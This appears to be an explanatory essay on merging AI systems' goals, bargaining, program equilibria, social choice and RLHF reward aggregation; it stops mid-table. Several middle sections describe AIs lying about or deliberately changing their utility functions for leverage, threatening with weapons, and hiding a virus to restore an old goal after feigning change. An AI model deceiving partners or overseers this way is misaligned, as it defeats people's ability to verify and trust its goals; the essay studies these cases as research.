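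Suppose a successor would succeed with probability 95% if it made paperclips and 90% if it made staples. With equal weights, paperclips have an expected utility of 0.475 and staples 0.45, so the successor makes only paperclips. The staple AI foresees this and refuses to merge. If the staple AI's weight rises above about 0.514, the successor makes only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses instead.

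Both AIs might accept a fair coin toss between the two goals, which would give one a 47.5% chance of success and the other 45%. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to both of those options. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an AI that is irrational by the usual standard, and that the standard may need to change.

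Harsanyi's theorem still holds in this example. With a staple weight of exactly 19/37 (about 0.514), the coin toss maximises the weighted sum, but so do making only paperclips and making only staples, so the weights give the successor no reason to prefer the toss.

One fix is to add a tie-breaking rule, such as "toss a fair coin whenever the two goals are equally good". This works only while the tie is exact. If the successor learned that staples had a 91% chance of success instead of 90%, it would stop tossing coins and make staples. Critch suggests slightly adjusting the parties' utility functions so that the flat parts of the edge become curved and each point has its own weights. That could help two AIs divide a cake, because an even split would become slightly better than giving one of them everything. It doesn't help here, because neither AI gets anything from a universe that is half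 paperclips and half staples.

A better fix is to hold the lottery first and give the successor whichever utility function wins. More generally, the AIs can bargain over the probabilities of different weights and then draw the weights at random. This lets them reach every point on a flat part of the edge. After the draw, the successor is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

The loser of such a lottery might back out, so the AIs should hand over their resources before the draw. They could give the resources to a successor that values paperclips if a certain coin lands heads and staples if it lands tails. This successor is rational by the usual standard too. But it would prefer heads, because paperclips are easier to make, so the AIs must make sure it can't influence the coin.

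The lottery solves Dai's first problem if both sides can trust the coin flip. But the resulting utility function is hardly a blend, because it gives no weight to one of the original goals.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility. The contents are worth 3 units to each. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

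If they merge and average their beliefs, the successor gives each guess a probability of 45%. An attempt is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the successor tries neither. The AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

No other way of merging their probabilities into one set would help, because a guess is worth trying only if its probability is above 2/3, and two different guesses can't both be that likely. Changing the weights on the two utility functions doesn't change this.

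Critch's solution is to let the successor keep both sets of beliefs and evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own probabilities. In the safe example, it could try both combinations and give the contents to the AI whose guess was right. Each AI would expect 2.7 from this plan, as much as without merging.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, prove a general rule of this kind. Let h be everything the machine has done and observed so far. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses the action a that maximises

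w₁ P₁(h) E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ P₂(h) E₂[U₂ | h, a].

P₁(h) is the probability that the first party would have assigned to the machine's observations, given the machine's actions, and E₁ is an average over the first party's beliefs. P₂(h) and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(h) always equals P₂(h), so the weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's. Otherwise, weight moves toward the party that has predicted the observations better.

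Both papers illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27. If it always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. A robot that gives their utility functions fixed weights can't follow the first policy, even though Alice and Bob both prefer it.

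The weights shift more gradually when the disagreement is weaker. Suppose there are two cakes and the starting weights are equal. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of looking red, Bob thinks each has a 40% chance, and both think the colours are independent. The robot should give someone a whole cake only if that person's share of the weight is above 2/3, because only then is 30 times the share more than 20.

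| Colours seen | Alice's share after first cake | First cake | Alice's share after second cake | Second cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.60 | Split | 0.69 | All to Alice |
| Red, green | 0.60 | Split | 0.50 | Split |
| Green, red | 0.40 | Split | 0.50 | Split |
| Green, green | 0.40 | Split | 0.31 | All to Bob |

After two red cakes, for example, Alice's weight is proportional to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and Bob's to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so Alice's share of the total weight is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. Alice and Bob each expect 40.4 from this policy, slightly more than the 40 they would each get if the robot split both cakes.

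The small bets add up. If there are a hundred cakes and 60 of them look red, Alice will end up with more than 99.9% of the weight. Bob will have stopped getting cake long before then, because he was slightly wrong about a colour that neither of them cares about.

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a small grid world. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero.

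In each case, the losing principal's estimate of its future reward dropped sharply when the agent began to favor the other principal. Desai and colleagues warn that such a drop may tempt a principal to end the cooperation. Both principals find the bet attractive beforehand, but it will last only if neither can withdraw its resources.

Critch also shows that the machine acts like a single rational agent with the odd belief that either Alice is right about the world and her goal is the correct one, or Bob is right about both. The agent updates how likely each possibility is as it gets evidence. A successor to Dai's AIs could therefore keep both sets of beliefs and still be rational by the usual standard.

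The rule assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they disagree only because Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, Alice should want to learn it instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that Alice might give up some weight in exchange for the information, but leaves the terms of the trade to future work.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both want the robot to bet, but they can't both be right about the colours. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country that could get a bridge to a fast-changing neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to end and expects the bridge to end it. Another treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that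 this gives an outside decision-maker no reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment may all agree to decide it by a two-thirds majority because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters are with it.

Dai's safe is a simple case of a more general impossibility that Mongin describes. Suppose the parties differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and a decision-maker with a single set of probabilities respects every strict preference they all share. Under some technical conditions, the decision-maker must then adopt one party's probabilities or one party's utility function outright. No such decision-maker is possible if it must also be indifferent whenever all the parties are, and follow any strict preference that some parties hold and none oppose.

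Mongin considers counting unanimity only when the parties agree on the probabilities and utilities behind it, which removes the contradiction. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes a condition that tests unanimity against beliefs that society considers reasonable, and shows that it is equivalent to averaging the parties' beliefs and utilities separately. Dai's two AIs refused to build a successor whose beliefs and utilities were averaged in this way.

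Whether their refusal matters depends on who is deciding. Two AIs that can walk away won't agree to a merger that looks bad to both of them, even if their reasons are incompatible, so Critch's rule is the better guide to what they would accept. Someone who designs an AI on behalf of a group has more freedom. An observer who gave each combination a 45% chance would value the two attempts at 2.7 in total and spending the money elsewhere at 4, so they could reasonably decline to pay for either attempt.

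Averaging probabilities can also go wrong when the parties have different evidence. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives a probability of only 10% that they drew an even number of white balls between them. The average is also 10%, even though they drew two. An observer who knew the set-up could work out from their answers that both had drawn white, since someone who had drawn black would have said 90%. AIs that plan to merge should therefore exchange their evidence before they combine their probabilities.

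### Bargaining over the weights

Each party to a merger has a fallback, which is what it expects if the talks fail. In a reply to *AI 2027*, the blogger Gatlen imagines that a war between the story's two AIs would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger in control and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker in control. Gatlen proposes a lottery that gives the stronger AI an 80% chance of control and the weaker a 20% chance, which keeps the ratio of their chances in a war. But both would prefer any lottery that gives the stronger AI between a 40% and a 90% chance over war, so they would still have a wide range to bargain over.

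The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should maximise the product of their gains over their fallbacks. In Gatlen's example, this gives the stronger AI 65% and the weaker 35%, a gain of 25 points each. Nash's rule has the advantage that rescaling either party's utilities doesn't change the result.

The rule also rewards threats. Suppose the stronger AI prepares a weapon that would destroy both sides in any war that the weaker AI would otherwise have won. This lowers the weaker AI's fallback from 10% to zero without improving the stronger AI's chances in a war. Nash's rule then gives the stronger AI 70%. An AI that expected its rival to follow the rule would have a reason to build such weapons before negotiating.

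Sometimes no lottery is acceptable to both AIs. For example, one might think it would win a war with probability 80%, while the other thinks it would win with probability 60%. If both expect the war to destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, they value their fallbacks at 64% and 48% of the whole. These add up to more than 100%, so no lottery can give both AIs as much as they expect from war. They could try to settle who is right, perhaps by simulating the war, but each might worry about revealing its plans.

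### Misstating a utility function, or changing it

A party can also gain by lying about what it wants. Suppose two AIs have agreed on weights of 0.55 and 0.45, with both utility functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They must choose between the first AI's favourite option, the second AI's favourite and a compromise. Each values its own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and the compromise at 0.6. If both are honest, the compromise has the highest weighted sum, at 0.6. If the first AI says that the compromise is worth nothing to it, the compromise scores only 0.27, and the first AI's favourite wins with 0.55.

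If the AIs could read each other's utility functions, such a lie would fail, but an AI might still gain by actually changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give the example of two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly alters itself so that it would hate to get less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. If both make this change, they get nothing.

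An AI would change its utility function only if it expected the change to turn out well by its current one. According to Miller and colleagues, this usually requires that others can observe at least part of the AI's utility function and that the AI cares how they treat it. Making goals easier to read therefore discourages AIs from lying about them but gives AIs a new reason to change them. If a merger uses the parties' current utility functions without considering how they came about, parties that changed theirs just beforehand will benefit.

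Even an honest merger may not last. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to each item. They then meet a powerful AI whose utility function rewards thumbtacks and penalises paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt that function. By their merged utility function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. After two voluntary changes to its utility function, the former paperclip maximiser is trying to rid the universe of paperclips.

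The agent could have protected itself by including a clause against any later change that its original utility function would rate as bad. But each party wants its own interests to be permanent and the other's to be easy to remove, so the partner might object to a clause that lets the old goal keep constraining the new one.

Miller and colleagues also consider many AIs competing so fiercely that a small disadvantage could be fatal. Each would repeatedly give up a little of its original goal to become a more trustworthy ally or a more effective negotiator. They might all converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to surviving among other AIs.

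### Checking what the successor will do

A dishonest AI does best if it convinces its partner that it has changed its goal when it hasn't. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might even hide a virus near its own code that would later restore the old goal, and then sincerely change. Its new self would not want to change back, so it would have to search for the virus. Because partners would know about this possibility, any change of goal would do less to win their trust.

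Game theorists have studied an idealised form of this problem, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves form such an equilibrium, but it is fragile because any difference in their code would prevent cooperation.

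*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that instead look for proofs about each other. One of these, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it.

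Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can prove that both programs cooperate.

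By the same logic, two copies of CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") defect against each other if their limit on proof length is large enough, even though the program looks more generous. If the limit is only ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that it defects is longer than that. Designers can therefore read both programs in full and still wrongly predict what they will do.

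Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put such results into a form a computer can check. They call full access to another program's code a strong assumption, because in practice an agent may only be able to question the other agent or know which company made it. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, agents that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation.

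*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible result that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. Reading each other's code therefore doesn't settle which of these results the players will choose. In Gatlen's example, the AIs could use such programs to enforce a 65% share or an 80% share equally well. They could also do so without merging their utility functions.

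Real programs are harder to check than DUPOC. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever do a certain thing, and programmers often fall back on crude tests. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host recalls a tournament in which many entrants' programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a particular piece of text. The host thought this could be better than nothing, but an entrant could cheat by putting the text in code that never runs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models went beyond matching text and wrote programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. These programs are still far simpler than a neural network with billions of weights.

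Two AIs that build a successor together can choose a design that is easy to check. If they can only train a neural network, they may be unsure what goal it has learned, even if they monitor the data and the training process. Gatlen's intuition is that there is about a 90% chance the stronger AI would need more than a year to extract its values and transfer them accurately. A delay that long would give people time to notice the plan or build a more capable rival.

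The weaker AI faces the greater risk, since the stronger one may be able to hide something in the design that the weaker can't find. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one. Suppose, as before, that the weaker AI has a 10% chance of winning a war, and that a dishonest successor would give it nothing. If the deal promises it a 20% chance of control, it should accept only if it is at least 50% sure that the successor is honest. If the deal promises 35%, it needs to be only about 29% sure. A stronger AI that can't prove its honesty may therefore have to offer better terms. But even a 60% share, which would leave the stronger AI no better off than war, isn't enough if the weaker AI is less than about 17% sure that the successor is honest.

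## Whether people's values fit one utility function

When two AIs merge, each can protect its own goal in the bargaining. But the argument for shared goals also requires, as its last premise, that people have reason to want the common function maximised. There are two separate reasons to doubt this. People disagree with one another, which would be a problem even if each person had a precise utility function. One person's values also may not fit on a single scale, so a machine that served only that person could still face a problem.

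### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose an AI manages a town's spare money, which can pay for a clinic, a library or a park. Three residents rank the options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Eli | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Fay | Park | Clinic | Library |

Two of the three residents prefer the clinic to the library, two prefer the library to the park, and two prefer the park to the clinic. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Each resident's preferences are consistent, but no utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because it would have to assign the clinic a higher number than the library, the library a higher number than the park, and the park a higher number than the clinic.

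If an AI simply obeyed majority votes, whoever set the order of the votes could control the outcome. If people vote first between the clinic and the library, and then between the winner and the park, the park wins. If they vote first between the library and the park, and then between the winner and the clinic, the clinic wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule won't remove every difficulty of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out what Arrow asked of a rule that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking:

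- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces an ordering, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it puts x above y.
- How it ranks x against y depends only on how people rank x against y.
- It has no dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Most voting methods in use give up the fourth. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) show in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* how much the result then depends on the method. In their example, 23 people rank three options.

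| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest victory in the majority cycle, A's over B, and picks B. C finishes above B under the Borda count only because of where people rank A. If A dropped out, B would beat C by 13 to 10.

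Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid its conclusion. Suppose we could measure how much each resident of the town cares.

| | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Fay | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 14 | 18 |

The totals put the clinic first, the park second and the library third, with no cycle. But they depend on each person's scale, like the sums in the prisoner's dilemma. If we double Eli's numbers, the totals become 19, 24 and 26, and the park wins, so we need a way to compare one person's units with another's.

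Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen disagreed and argued that a planner may be justified in using such comparisons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). Sen's view is hard to reject in extreme cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who will fall severely ill if the first doesn't wear it. Almost anyone would say that the second person has more at stake. It is much less clear how to establish that Eli cares about a library exactly as much as Dana cares about a clinic, and a small error there changes the winner.

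### One reward model for many people

Companies that train language models already combine many people's judgments into one function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats disagreement as noise around a single correct judgment. When people really do disagree, the reward model still combines their judgments into one score for each answer, though no one has chosen how to weigh them against each other.

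With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rate against a random other answer equals its actual win rate, so answers that win more often score higher. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

It also makes the result depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data. Suppose 60 people prefer answer X to answer Y and 40 prefer Y to X, so X wins. Now add a paraphrase of Y that everyone likes slightly less than Y. The 60 rank X first, Y second and the paraphrase last, while the 40 rank Y first, the paraphrase second and X last. Y now wins by 140 Borda points to 120, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Language models often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe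 a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide which answers count as near-copies.

Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they compute scores from features that many answers share instead of learning a separate score for each answer. Fitting these scores to all the comparisons at once can make a model rank one answer above another even when everyone preferred the second, which no standard voting rule does.

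Better engineering might cure these faults, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, identify a loss that remains even with unlimited data of the usual kind. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could have given users to the average utility the method's model gives them. In their analysis, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If β is 5, a user picks the better answer 99% of the time when the gap in utility is 1, and 62% when it is 0.1.

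Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer, while the remaining 80% get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The average utility is 0.20 for a and only 0.08 for every other answer. But in comparisons, the 20% who strongly prefer a almost exactly offset the 80% who slightly prefer the alternative, so a wins about half the time against each other answer. The other answers also win half the time against one another. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look the same whichever answer has the highest average utility, and with many answers a method will probably fail to identify it.

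Gölz and colleagues prove that in this setting no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. The bound grows with β because people who always pick the better answer reveal nothing about how much better it is. RLHF does worse than this bound. Its distortion is at most the square of the bound, about 6.4 in this case, if training can move the model as far as it likes. Companies usually keep the model close to its original behaviour, and then the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. The reward model may fit comparisons with an answer that the language model almost never gives, and so misjudge the answers it does give.

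One method, Nash learning from human feedback, does achieve the bound. It uses no reward model and looks for a way of answering that does at least as well, on average, as any alternative in direct comparisons. In the town with the three residents, it would pick the clinic, the library and the park with probability 1/3 each. An agent that maximises a single utility function never needs to choose at random like this, so the method with the best guarantee is one that doesn't force people's judgments onto a single scale. These results describe worst cases, though, and the average user of an ordinary model may lose much less.

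Asking each user for more than one comparison would also help. If users split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong opposing preferences. One comparison from each user can't distinguish these cases, but Halpern and colleagues report that two can, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

Even complete information wouldn't determine how to combine the utilities. Suppose one answer gives every user a utility of 2, and another gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the first answer has the higher product. Choosing whether to maximize the sum or the product is a moral decision about how much fairness matters.

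### Several people with one assistant

The assistance games described earlier have one person and one machine with the same goal. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a machine that serves several people and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person still wants to maximise their own reward, so the game no longer has common payoffs, and people may gain by misleading the machine.

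In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the system takes the average. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3 but reports 0, which lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to 3. Misreporting wouldn't help if the system took the median, which is 6 either way.

The median works because each person wants a single number to be as close as possible to their own. When people's wishes are more complicated, a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard rules out any comparable fix. A rule that always makes honesty everyone's best strategy must limit the outcome to two possibilities, let one person choose, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues show that a common way of learning from demonstrations is also easy to manipulate in practice, because a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading demonstration.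 They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist comments in less than a day.

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from things people do for real. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, and a tie leads to a random choice. One voter values the options at 6, 4 and 0, and the other two have voted for the second and the third. An honest vote produces a tie, worth 3.33 on average. A vote for the second option makes it win, which is worth 4, so the voter gains by lying. Now suppose that voting means doing a piece of work whose results the voter keeps, and that these results matter as much as the machine's decision. An honest vote is then worth 6 + 3.33 = 9.33, and a dishonest one 4 + 4 = 8. They calculate that this reduces the share of possible preferences under which a voter could gain by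 lying from 1/3 to 1/9.

The remedy is weakest for the most powerful machines. If rewards are whole numbers up to 10, it guarantees honesty only if the person's own work counts more than ten times as much as what the machine does afterwards. No one's demonstration would count that much compared with the decisions of an AI that ran an economy.

A machine that serves only one person avoids these problems by leaving everyone else out. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. In one example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people using the network, and the system makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because the goal he gave the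 system was too narrow, but if he finds out and doesn't care, only social alignment has failed. A machine that succeeds at an assistance game with one person is therefore socially aligned only if that person cares enough about everyone else.

### Careers that no number can rank

The second objection would arise even if Mark were the only person in the world. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which don't all reduce to one scale. Isaiah Berlin made the best-known case for this in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), arguing that goods such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that there is no common measure for deciding how much of one to give up for the other. Philosophers call such values or options incommensurable.

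The main argument that two options can be unequal without either being better uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. A slightly higher salary would improve the legal career, but it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. If the two original careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made the legal career better than the musical one. So neither original career is better, and they aren't equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

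If the argument is sound, no single utility function can describe this person's preferences, because it would give each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A set of functions can describe them. For example, one function could stress security and another self-expression, and the person would prefer x to y only if both functions give x the higher number.

| | Security function | Self-expression function |
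|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 6 | 3 |
| Better-paid lawyer | 7 | 4 |
| Clarinettist | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank the better-paid legal career above the original one but disagree about how either compares with music, as Raz's example requires. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can always describe an agent in this way if the agent meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions other than completeness, including a suitable form of continuity.

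Averaging the two functions would give a single one, but the ranking would depend on weights that the person's values don't determine. With equal weights, the clarinettist scores 6 and ranks above both legal careers. With 70% of the weight on security, the clarinettist scores 5.2, between the original legal career at 5.1 and the better-paid one at 6.1.

Agents that share a set of utility functions miss some of the benefits of sharing a single one. Suppose two copies of an assistant handle this person's job offers. The first copy turns down the better-paid legal post in favour of an orchestra, which the preferences allow. The second copy, unaware of that choice, swaps the orchestra for the original, lower-paid legal post, which the preferences also allow. The person ends up with a job that both functions rank below the better-paid post. This can't happen with a single function if neither copy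 accepts a swap that lowers its value. The copies could avoid the problem by never accepting anything worse than an option already given up, but each would have to know what the other had turned down.

Not everyone accepts that incommensurable options exist. Perhaps one career is better and we just can't tell which. In that case a single scale exists, and a machine that knew enough could find it. The philosopher John Broome, among others, thinks "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which career is better. Several utility functions would then describe the person equally well, and a designer who chose one would be deciding something the person's values leave open. Chang holds that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which a single scale can't represent. In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative,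 yet we can compare them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work for a narrow task, where people are willing to trade off their values, but they doubt that one can guide an assistant across a whole life. For example, someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a richer one without political freedom, and be unable to rank the two. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind. They also argue that preferences come from people's reasons and values, and change as people learn, adapt to what is available or take up a new way of life. A machine could therefore satisfy a utility function and still serve a person badly if it locked in their current preferences or influenced their future ones without their noticing.

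### Norms without a common goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers give an AI the standards that suit its role. When a person faces a hard choice, a good assistant would help them understand the options and leave the decision to them, rather than pretending to know the answer. Where an AI affects many people, those people should negotiate its standards, and different systems could have different ones. For example, most users might enjoy a model that wrote copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences would favor allowing it, but a negotiated rule could give the copyright holders a veto.

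Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing... quilt*, go further and reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. They think societies hold together through laws, conventions and institutions, which work even when people's values don't converge. Members of a legislature can disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws because they follow the same procedures. A litigant may obey a ruling they think is wrong because they accept the court's authority.

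For AI, this means systems that adapt to their setting, so that a joke suited to a comedy-writing assistant doesn't turn up in technical support. Communities would adjust the norms of the systems they use, the systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them.

This is a rival route to cooperation, in which agents follow common norms but keep their different goals. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can work as long as agents lose more than they gain by breaking the norms, so somebody must be able to penalise violations. Leibo and colleagues recognise the danger and want institutions that stop any person, company or AI from becoming dominant. If one AI became dominant anyway, other agents could no longer enforce the norms against it, and its goals would matter a great deal.

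Having many AIs also brings back the risk of conflict between them, which a shared utility function was meant to remove. Conitzer and colleagues compare a society that disagrees about AI to a group that splits up when it can't agree on a restaurant, so that everyone eats somewhere they like. Unlike restaurants, though, AIs built for different groups might fight each other. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may be best to avoid having AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely.

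### How far the defenders' replies go

Defenders of a common utility function can reply to the Condorcet cycle that an AI needn't work from rankings alone. In Harsanyi's theorem, a compromise is a weighted sum of people's utilities, which measure the strength of their preferences as revealed by their choices among gambles. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't make a consistent common objective impossible. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should consider every position equally likely. But equal weights mean nothing until someone has put people's utilities on the same scale. The reply also depends on each person having a complete utility function, so it doesn't answer the second objection.

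A more modest defence is that people agree on enough to guide an AI. Korinek and Balwit suggest that an AI should follow the partial ordering that society accepts. In a partial ordering, people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Human rights work this way by ruling some things out and leaving the rest open. Dana, Eli and Fay share no ranking of the clinic, the library and the park, but all three would rank burning the money last. This defence works for prohibitions, including the most important ones, but it doesn't supply a function to maximise. Two AIs that shared only the prohibitions could still fight over everything else.

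Leibo and colleagues doubt that people agree as much as they seem to, even on core values. Nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction, but anyone designing a policy to prevent it has to decide which sacrifices are acceptable, who makes them and which parts of human life to preserve. People who share the goal disagree about these choices. They can still agree that a particular plan would be a catastrophe, and that is often enough to justify prohibiting it.

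Others look to what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together. This handles disagreements that come from mistakes. If Eli opposes the clinic only because of a false belief about its cost, an informed Eli may change sides, which would remove the cycle. It works less well when people understand each other and still want different things. Leibo and colleagues argue that education, information and time have left many such disagreements in place. That is evidence against easy convergence, though nobody has observed people under the idealised conditions the proposal describes. A cautious version would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree, which is again a narrow core, though perhaps a larger one. And if the two careers Raz's lawyer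 is considering are incommensurable, thinking longer may not settle which one to choose.

The last reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. The town will spend its money on something, and leaving the choice to a council or a market also favours some residents over others. The trade-off exists whether or not anyone writes down a utility function, but writing one down at least lets people see the weights and argue about them. This reply is correct but incomplete, and it counts against any suggestion that norms are neutral. RLHF, for example, weights people's preferences in ways that nobody chose and few people can see.

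But people can make one trade-off without having a scale that settles all of them. The person who becomes a clarinettist may reasonably choose security next time, because the first choice didn't fix an exchange rate between music and money for every later one. A town can likewise build the clinic this year and vote again next year. If an AI treated the first decision as a measurement of what the town values and kept maximising that, the town would lose its second vote.

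## Errors in the shared objective

Even if everyone in a town agrees about what its money should achieve, someone still has to turn that agreement into an objective for the AI that manages the money. AI researchers call this "specification", and they use "proxy" for an objective that stands in for what people really want. A small mistake in a proxy can do a lot of harm, and agents that share the proxy will all make the same mistake.

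### Leaving something out

Suppose the town has 100 to divide between clinics and parks. If it spends *a* on clinics and *b* on parks, the true value to residents is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Returns diminish, because each doubling of either amount adds the same value, about 0.69. The best plan is to spend 50 on each. But the person who writes the AI's objective forgets about parks, so the AI maximises *a*.

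| Spent on clinics (the AI's objective) | Spent on parks | True value |
|---|---|---|
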